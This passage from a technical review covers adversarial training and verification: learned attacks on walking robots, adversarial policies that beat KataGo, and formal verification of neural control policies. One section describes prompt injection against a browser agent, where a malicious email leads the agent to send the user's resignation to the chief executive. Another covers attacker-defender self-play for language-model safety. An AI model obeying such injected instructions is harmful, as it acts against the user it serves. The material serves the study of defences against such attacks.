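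Instability covers falling, tilting and shaking. Because each attack carries a penalty of λ, the adversary learns to attack when the robot is vulnerable, such as when it moves from flat ground onto stairs. The adversary's training objective also subtracts the policy's expected return, which rewards the adversary for making the policy perform badly. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, as in the force-based methods described earlier.

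The researchers compared this with domain randomization that used the same kinds of disturbance within the same limits. They tested each policy in 20 real-world trials on each terrain.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Altogether, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and the randomized policy in 64. The three-attempt gap on grass could be chance, but the overall difference is too large for that. It may not be entirely due to the adversary, though, because adversarial training started from a policy that could already walk, and the paper does not state whether the randomized policy received as much training in total.

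In simulation, Zhang and colleagues also tried an adversary that attacked at every step. Policies trained against it became so cautious that they performed worse than the domain-randomized policy when undisturbed. Training with selective attacks harmed normal performance less. For whole-body movements, a penalty of λ = 0.1 per attack worked best. A much lower penalty led to attacks when the robot was stable, and a much higher one left too few attacks to learn from.

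### Learned attacks on walking controllers

A controller that performs well in the field can still have hidden weaknesses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such weaknesses in a later ANYmal controller from the same laboratory. This controller had also competed in the DARPA challenge and rarely failed in practice. The researchers froze it and trained an adversary to make the robot fall.

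The adversary could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3°, and push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kg. The researchers limited how fast each attack could change and penalized abrupt attacks, because real errors do not flip between extremes. An orientation error of 3° is realistic, since the robot's own estimate was sometimes off by almost that much on flat indoor ground.

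In simulation, no single type of attack could make the robot fall, but any two together could. The real robot also lost its balance on flat ground when the researchers combined false orientation readings with harmful commands, and they stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. With the orientation error limited to 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot, so in this case the simulator predicted the weakness well.

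Ordinary tests can miss such failures. A simpler walking policy survived random pushes of up to 100 newtons in all 1,000 simulated trials, but a learned adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Three succeeded, and the fastest took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for the adversary.

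The adversary's reward was critical. An adversary rewarded with the negative of the robot's reward made the robot walk badly but never fall. A fall ends the episode with a reward of zero, while poor walking keeps adding penalties, so the adversary gained more by keeping the robot upright. Testing with this zero-sum reward could therefore have made the controller appear safe.

The researchers then retrained the controller with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. New adversaries failed to topple the robot under the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot. The retrained controller also kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard, where it quickly lost its balance under the original. Retraining hardly changed how accurately the robot followed speed commands.

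Retraining protects mainly against the attacks that the adversary found. In another simulated test, the initial policy had never practised against sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled it by pushing from the left. Retraining fixed that weakness, but a second adversary toppled it from the right. Retraining against both made the policy more stable on both sides. Shi and colleagues stress that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness. They also left out attacks that falsify the terrain readings, which make up 208 of the controller's inputs.

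### How much does each part contribute?

Most successful robots use several methods together, so their overall results do not show which method was responsible. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to isolating the effect of a single method.

| Method tested | Comparison | Where measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Cube-tracking vision network with and without it | Real camera images | Orientation error of 8° with it, 129° without |
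| Curriculum and wider ranges | ADR and hand-chosen ranges | Real hand | 13.3 and 2.7 successes |
| Curriculum | ADR and fixed ranges | Simulation | ADR learned much faster |
| Curriculum | Adaptive and uniformly random terrain | Simulation | Higher success with the curriculum |
| Adversary | Chosen and random disturbances | Real humanoid | 90 and 64 successes in 100 |

Randomization has the largest effect in the table, but the network in that test estimated the cube's position and did not control the hand. When trained without randomization, the network was more accurate on simulated images, with an orientation error of 4° instead of 7°, but useless on real ones.

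Training against an adversary seems to add robustness beyond what randomization provides. In simulation, Shi and colleagues measured the smallest pushing force that a learned adversary needed to topple a walking robot. Training the robot's policy with random pushes raised this force, and retraining it against an adversary raised it further. However, they did not compare this with a policy given the same amount of extra training with random pushes alone.

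Almost all the evidence on what the curriculum itself contributes comes from simulation, and most of it shows faster learning or higher success after a fixed amount of training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning* (Song, 2024) reports that, on simulated tasks, a curriculum of recombined scenarios made policies two to eight times less likely to fail than leading alternatives. A curriculum may still be essential on hardware if the policy could not learn to handle the full range of conditions without one.

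None of these studies varied the curriculum and the adversary independently on a real robot. Doing so would require four kinds of policy (trained with both methods, only the curriculum, only the adversary, or neither), all with the same disturbance limits and the same amount of training. Testing one policy of each kind twenty times on each of five terrains would take 400 walks. Training several policies of each kind, to allow for differences between training runs, would multiply that number several times.

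## Do trained defences hold against new opponents?

Shi and colleagues' walking robot learned to resist one adversary but failed against a second that pushed from the other side. Similar failures happen when the adversary is another player in a game, with no special power over the victim's body or sensors. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy. It is trained to beat one victim and can affect what the victim observes only through its own behaviour. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a driverless car but cannot directly alter its camera image.

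As with learned attacks on observations, the victim's network is fixed, so finding a strong adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the victim as part of the environment. If the victim takes action b in state s with probability π(b|s), the adversary faces an MDP with transition probabilities

P′(s, a, s′) = sum over b of π(b|s) · P(s, a, b, s′)

The attacker has to play against the victim many times but does not need to see inside its network.

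### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between two simulated robots. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

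To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. They also retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | First adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 78% | about 1% |
| Retrained against both | 57% | about 10% |

A runner that couldn't see its opponent did worse against the normal blocker but almost always beat the adversary. The adversary therefore won because of how the runner reacted to seeing it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain these wins, because a blocker that moved randomly or lay motionless won less than 1% of games.

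The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of robot. In a sumo game where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries were much weaker in a version of the game with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an adversary with a simpler body controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes, though they compared only two kinds of body.

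Retraining fixed the runner's known weakness but made it worse at normal play, as the normal blocker's share of wins rose from 47% to 57%. A runner retrained against the adversary alone lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining still helped somewhat, because the new adversaries needed physical contact to win, and the researchers hoped that many more rounds of retraining would give broader protection.

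### The attack on KataGo

These simulated robots were not very good at their games, so a much stronger policy might not share their weaknesses. The board game Go allows a tougher test. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by self-play, is far better than any human under normal conditions. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

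Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that could only place stones or pass. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game, so the researchers used a curriculum that began with a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training and moved to later versions and more search as the adversary's win rate rose.

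The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo treated those stones as lost and passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer Go scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, territory that still contains enemy stones does not count, so the adversary won.

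Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and repeated the attack. The new adversary exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo responded to the threat. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

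Even amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. But its ring attack also worked on other superhuman programs that the adversary had never trained against, and human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers and outside researchers both tried to remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

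In the first defence, KataGo's developers began starting some of its self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings in December 2022. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Further training against the defended program brought that adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% of the computation that went into the defence, and changed its strategy only slightly.

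Another adversary found an attack that does not use a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and KataGo could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary used 6% as much computation as KataGo.

The second defence was repeated adversarial training. Starting from the undefended KataGo and the original ring adversary, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of two steps:

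1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary stops rising.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.

KataGo soon learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time when it used a moderate amount of search. The final adversary could still beat the final KataGo, after using 26% as much computation in total. The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It started from an early network that did not yet use the ring attack, and rediscovered a variant of that attack with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo had used.

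The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The convolutional network processes the board mostly through small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognizing a ring that stretches across the board. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it played at about the level of top professionals, but it was still vulnerable.

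The table gives results for different amounts of search. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project by the research organization FAR.AI.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Two-stone attack | 512 | 91% |
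| Same | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect, particularly when the victim searched more. But Go should be an easy case for robustness, because the program is much stronger than people, its opponent has a limited choice of legal moves, and novices quickly learn to defend against the ring attack once somebody explains it.

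Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spots, so neither side has much incentive to explore positions that both misjudge. The same concern applies to driving policies trained by self-play. Varied reward weights made GIGAFLOW's traffic more diverse, but none of its drivers was trained specifically to find the policy's mistakes.

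### Has Go become more robust since then?

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable on every such position.

Wu's explanation concerns "eyes", empty points enclosed by a group of stones. A group with two real eyes cannot be captured. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in training games, so the network extends the ordinary pattern to cases where it is wrong. Adding examples corrects many of these cases, but the sizes of the groups, their eyes and the empty points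 around them can combine in too many ways for the examples to cover them all.

A different network architecture might generalize better from the same examples. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. This was measured on 24 recorded games from Wang's study, so it doesn't show how well the new network would hold up against an opponent that had adapted to it.

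KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but no tests against trained adversaries. The earlier transformer lost to a retrained adversary, so stronger normal play does not show that the weakness has gone.

### Trained attackers for a browser agent

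Developers now use similar methods to protect language-model agents. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. The attacker does not need access to the model or to the user's computer.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a defence for the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator shows it how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacker can revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that still succeed and continue with the user's task.

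The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained model and used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

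OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, and this may help it find weaknesses before they do. But OpenAI published no failure rates from before or after the retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Self-play between attacker and defender models

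More detailed results exist for a related problem, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get a harmful answer from the model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to judge, and the defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Other models then classify the request and the answer, and the two roles receive opposite rewards based on the result.

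A defender could avoid all harm by refusing every request. Some of the original requests are therefore harmless, and the attacker rewrites these to look suspicious. The defender loses reward if it refuses them, so it has to learn to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. The proof assumes that the defender gets a negative reward for a harmful answer and zero for a refusal. The defender can always refuse, so its expected reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. If some prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

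The guarantee depends on the reward model judging safety correctly, and nothing ensures that training reaches the equilibrium. The practical version also adds rewards and training data that the theorem's simple game does not include. Similarly, idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, yet Wang and colleagues' adversaries easily exploited KataGo, which was trained by self-play.

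In experiments on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. Training the attacker alongside the defender also made its attacks 17.8% more diverse in meaning than training it against a fixed defender did, where its attacks converged on a few themes.

Results were weaker when the attacks adapted to the finished model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents AdvGame, a related method from around the same time, and compares it with Self-RedTeam and the original model. Against four adaptive attackers, the original model gave harmful answers in about 45% to 62% of cases. Self-RedTeam reduced this to between 23% and 41%, and AdvGame to between 7% and 25%.

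For Self-RedTeam, the reduction is 17% to 62%, depending on the attacker. AdvGame's developers ran the comparison, which may favour their method, although they reported that Self-RedTeam did slightly better against one attack. AdvGame was strongest against prompts in readable language, the main target of its training. Its highest failure rate, about 25%, came from a different kind of attack, so robustness again depended partly on how closely the new attack resembled those in training.

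### Why another round of training does not settle the matter

Each round of adversarial training trains the policy only on failures that the current adversary finds. This changes the policy's behaviour in those situations and, with luck, in similar ones. Failures that the adversary missed may remain, and changing the network may create new ones. If the next adversary fails, the policy may have become robust, or the adversary may have searched badly.

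In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the Go experiment, the adversary did poorly against the KataGo version it was training to beat. But the ninth adversary later beat all three of these versions, even when they used a great deal of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that these versions had been no more robust than the final one. If they had stopped after one of those rounds, they might have concluded that the defence was working.

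Attackers also have the advantage of moving second. A developer has to release some version of a policy, and an attacker can then search that version for weaknesses. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, includes an attacker that automates this kind of search. The paper describes retraining a malicious-text detector on the attacks it missed as useful, but the attacker can run the same search again on the retrained detector.

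Tests with old attacks can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for corrupted camera images. Filtering the images was little help to control agents once the attacker took the filter into account.

These results don't show that adversarial training must fail. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. In their repeated training, the attack side used 18 times as much computation as the defence side. With faster ways to find varied attacks, a defender might train on enough of them to cover the important weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training methods that maintain many different strategies, and defences that keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness. Both remain proposals for Go. Even if one of them stopped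 an attack, that alone would not prove that no other attack could succeed.

### Is a higher cost for attackers good enough?

OpenAI's case for retraining is that it can make successful attacks harder and more expensive, even if it doesn't remove every weakness. The Go results give some support for this. After nine rounds of training, the new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096, which is eight times as much search. The attackers used 1,401 days of processing time on a data-centre graphics chip and made no further progress.

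How much retraining protects against attacks depends on whether an attacker has to repeat the work for every target. If retraining cuts the success rate of malicious web pages from 10% to 1%, an attacker who has to prepare each attempt separately needs an average of 100 attempts per success instead of 10, and each failure is another chance for somebody to notice. But if a million agents read the same page with no extra work by the attacker, a 1% success rate still means 10,000 successes.

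Attacks that take a lot of compute to find can also be easy to repeat. Human experts reproduced several of the Go attacks by hand, including ones against defended programs. Making the first adversary harder to train therefore gives little protection if its strategy is easy to copy. Quick updates to the defended program help because they can make a known attack obsolete before it spreads. OpenAI repeatedly finds attacks and retrains for this purpose, although the company has not published evidence of how much time this gains.

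Some defences do not rely on the model recognizing an attack. The strongest systems in the *AutoDojo* tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the inputs to an agent's actions may come from. For example, such a rule could require an agent paying a bill to take the account number from the user's own records, so the agent could not use a number from a malicious email even if the model failed to recognize the attack. OpenAI similarly advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, give it narrow tasks, and check before it sends an email or completes a purchase. These limits can reduce the damage from undiscovered attacks.

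## Why is passing tests not a proof, and what can be proved today?

A successful attack proves that a policy can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves very little, because a policy is safe only if no failure exists anywhere in a stated set of conditions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, the search for a case that breaks a requirement, from verification, which aims to prove that no such case exists. Every adversary described so far does falsification. Theorems about training methods do not verify a policy either. PAIRED's theorem, for example, describes an ideal equilibrium and proves nothing about any particular trained network.

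### What random tests can show

Random tests cannot prove that a policy never fails, but they can limit how often it does. Suppose the policy fails in a fraction ε of randomly drawn trials (here ε is a failure rate, not a perturbation budget). The chance of n independent trials without a failure is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. If

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

then n trials without a failure show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the failure rate is below ε. With both ε and δ at 1%, n is 459. To show at the same confidence that a policy fails less than once in a billion trials, a tester needs about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. At ten seconds each, they would take about 1,460 years. GIGAFLOW's simulator got through 9,500 years of driving in under ten days, so such a test is possible in simulation, but the result would only limit the rate of failures in the simulator.

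The bound also requires a fixed policy and trials drawn from the same distribution as the conditions of use. If a developer retrains the policy after a failure, the trial count restarts at zero.

The bound also doesn't apply to pushes that an adversary chooses. Shi and colleagues' simple walking policy didn't fall in 1,000 trials with random pushes, so we can be 99% confident that such pushes topple it less than 0.5% of the time. However, a learned adversary made the same policy fall every time.

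Trials chosen by an adversary do not give this bound directly. The adversary picks each one in response to earlier results, so the trials are neither independent nor typical of normal use. For example, 459 failed attacks may all have tested the same harmless part of the input space. A high success rate among attacks also does not mean the policy fails often in normal use. A tester can correct for the difference from normal use by weighting each trial by how likely it is in normal use, divided by how likely the adversary was to choose it. But this correction misses failures on inputs the adversary had no chance of choosing.

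Failures can also occupy a very small part of the input space. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) trained thousands of policies for a grid game and for robot navigation, then used verification to map where they fail. The failures sometimes clustered in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss, and these regions moved unpredictably during training. If such a region fills 0.001% of the input space, 459 random inputs have about a 0.5% chance of hitting it.

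### Proving a single decision safe

The most mature methods verify one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier receives the policy network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. X contains every sensor reading within a fixed distance of the true one, and Y contains every output that makes the robot drive forward. The verifier checks whether any x in X gives an f(x) in Y.

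An exact solver translates the network and the unsafe condition into a system of constraints and searches for a solution, which would be a concrete input that makes the policy fail. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the decision is safe for all of the infinitely many inputs in X.

The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. The most common one, ReLU, outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A solver may have to consider both cases for every unit, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The problem is NP-hard, and the running time of exact solvers can grow exponentially with network size.

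Bound propagation avoids this search by calculating a range that must contain every possible output. Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.1

for x between 0 and 1, and suppose that the output must stay above 0. The simplest method treats the two ReLU terms separately. The first lies in [0, 1] and the second, with its minus sign, in [−0.5, 0]. Adding these ranges and the constant gives [−0.4, 1.1], which includes negative numbers, so the requirement remains undecided. In fact f(x) = 0.5x + 0.1 on this range and never falls below 0.1. The bound is loose because it combines the highest value of one term with the lowest value of the other, although both depend on the same x.

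Splitting the input range reduces this error. On a range from a to b, the lower bound is a − 0.5b + 0.1 and the upper bound is b − 0.5a + 0.1. The verifier splits every undecided range in half and tries again:

| Range of x | Bounds on f(x) | Is f(x) > 0 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−0.4, 1.1] | No, so split |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.1, 0.85] | Yes |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.15, 0.6] | No, so split |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.475] | Yes |
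| [0, 0.25] | [−0.025, 0.35] | No, so split |
| [0.125, 0.25] | [0.1, 0.2875] | Yes |
| [0, 0.125] | [0.0375, 0.225] | Yes |

The four ranges marked "Yes" cover everything from 0 to 1, so together they prove the requirement. This procedure is called branch and bound. With many inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Linear relaxation gives better bounds, so proofs need fewer splits. It keeps each bound as a linear function of x instead of a range. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) is x, so the two terms combine to 0.5x + 0.1 and the proof needs no splitting. If a unit's input can be either negative or positive, the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, which leaves some error. The verifier can then split on that unit, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, does this for many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

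The decision is safe for every input in the range if the whole bound lies outside the unsafe set, and unsafe for every input if the whole bound lies inside it. A bound that only partly overlaps the unsafe set proves neither, so the verifier has to split the range further, tighten the bound or find a concrete input that fails. In the first row of the table, for example, the bound overlapped the negative numbers although the network never outputs one.

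Even a successful proof may show only that the policy is consistent. For example, if a policy turns left at one sensor reading, a verifier can prove that it turns left at every nearby reading, but this doesn't show that turning left is a good choice.

### How large are the networks that verifiers can handle?

The organizers of the field's annual competition run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, was close behind with 3,108.

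The results also show that finding proofs is much harder than finding counterexamples. The organizers included a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which tries a gradient attack and then calculates bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

The best-known problems come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 45 networks each have five inputs and 300 ReLU units. When researchers first tried to verify these networks in 2017, checking some properties took days, and other checks never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per check.

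Some problems involve much larger networks, but these problems are narrower. For example, one image classifier has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 problems change only a single pixel. Many of the problems come from image recognition, so we can infer little about control policies from the overall success rate.

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on small policies for control tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Many tools took similar amounts of time on ACAS Xu, but on the control policies the exact solvers fell behind as the number of properties grew. α,β-CROWN and a similar tool, ModelVerification.jl, performed best on those policies. Exact solvers remain useful for debugging because they return a concrete example of a failure.

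Verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once. Two sets of problems test for such errors. One contains hidden failures that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, and the other consists of logic puzzles with known answers.

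Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with rounded numbers, so an output very close to the limit may be safe on one machine and unsafe on another. The organizers' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

### From one decision to a whole episode

A policy's decisions can each look safe and still lead to a crash, because small errors add up. Closed-loop reachability therefore analyzes the policy and its environment together. It starts with a set of possible initial states, bounds the policy's actions there, and uses a model of the physics to bound the next states. It repeats this for each time step. The policy is safe up to the last step if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. Proving that the policy also reaches its goal requires one of the sets to lie entirely inside the goal region.

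Loose bounds are more serious here because each step's error carries into the next. Suppose a vehicle's position is x, the policy moves it by −0.5x, and it starts between 0 and 1. Its next position is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the true range shrinks to [0, 0.5], [0, 0.25] and [0, 0.125] over three steps. If the verifier treats x and −0.5x as independent, it gets [−0.5, 1], [−1, 1.25] and [−1.625, 1.75]. The vehicle is approaching 0, but the calculated range grows by half at every step.

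*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this error by extending linear relaxation to the physics. Its tool, CLIPPER, first calculates a simple box of possible states at each step. If the boxes are too loose, it expresses later states as linear functions of the starting state, which would give the exact answer in the example above. It can also split the set of possible states mid-episode.

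The requirements in four of the twelve test problems do not appear to hold. The table gives the time that CLIPPER and CORA, the strongest earlier tool, needed to prove the other eight.

| Task | State variables | Simulated time | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Stabilizing a cart | 4 | 20 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Steering a car to a target | 4 | 10 s | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
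| Controlling the rotation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 3.5 s | undecided |
| Navigating past an obstacle, ordinary policy | 4 | 6 s | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| The same, adversarially trained policy | 4 | 6 s | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | 4 | 40 s | undecided | undecided |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | undecided | undecided |

None of these policies has more than 512 hidden units, and the proofs cover at most 20 seconds. The four other tools in the comparison could not settle the last two tasks either. A result is undecided when the bounds are too loose or the calculation fails, so it does not mean that the policy is unsafe.

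Both tools verified the adversarially trained navigation policy much faster than the other one, although the two have the same architecture. This suggests that robust training makes verification easier, but does not prove it, because there was only one policy of each kind.

These proofs also depend on the physics model. Akinwande and colleagues used a standard approximation to convert continuous motion into discrete time steps, so their results do not cover what happens between steps or any error in the equations.

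Other methods work backwards from the unsafe states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats the policy and the disturbance as opponents in a zero-sum game and calculates the states from which one side can force the outcome. This has traditionally required a grid over all states. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solution instead, but the approximation isn't a proof until someone verifies it. Li and colleagues' learned boundary between safe and unsafe states has the same weakness.

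### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Forward reachability calculates one step after another. A Lyapunov function can prove that a system settles at a target state, however long it runs, by checking what happens in a single step from every state. It assigns each state x a number V(x) that meets three conditions, where x′ is the next state and the target is 0:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else
- V(x′) < V(x) everywhere except at the target

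V behaves like the energy of a pendulum that friction slowly brings to rest. In the vehicle example, V(x) = x² works because the next position is 0.5x, so V falls from x² to 0.25x² at every step. This proves that the vehicle approaches 0 and stays near it, even though the separate ranges grew.

A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe region, whether or not it reaches a goal. Its value B(x) is below zero at every starting state and above zero at every unsafe state, and no step can raise it from below zero to above zero. If positions beyond −1 and 1 are unsafe and the vehicle starts between them, B(x) = x² − 1 works, because B is 0.25x² − 1 after the next step, which is still below zero.

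For most robots, the conditions hold only in part of the state space. Engineers look for a level c such that every state with V(x) ≤ c lies inside that part. If V starts at or below c, it can never rise above c, so the system stays where the proof applies and moves towards the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system reaches the target, and the proof usually covers only part of this region.

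Finding V or B by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so researchers also train a neural network to represent the function, with a penalty wherever it breaks a condition. Manganaris and colleagues note that the learned function may still be invalid, because training checks only a finite sample of states and the network may be unable to represent any valid function. A verifier therefore has to check the conditions over the whole region, combining the policy, the physics and the learned function in one calculation.

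This check is often the hardest part. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions, while exact solvers become too slow. But progress is quick. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that more than halved the running time for Lyapunov functions.

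The systems are still small. The 2026 competition's safety certificates cover control tasks with two to six state variables, and its Lyapunov problems use a six-variable quadrotor that moves in a plane. To make the Lyapunov problems easier, the designers replaced the quadrotor's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it, so a proof applies to that imitation. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a solver to confirm that a learned controller keeps an iron ball at a set height in a three-variable system.

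One of the larger examples is a quadrotor with ten variables. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) proved that the quadrotor's possible paths converge within a stated region. The policy and the certificate were trained together in under ten minutes.

### Mapping the unsafe regions

A single counterexample does not show whether a failure is a rare exception or affects half of all inputs. Enumeration methods look for the entire set of inputs that lead to an unsafe decision. Finding that set is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

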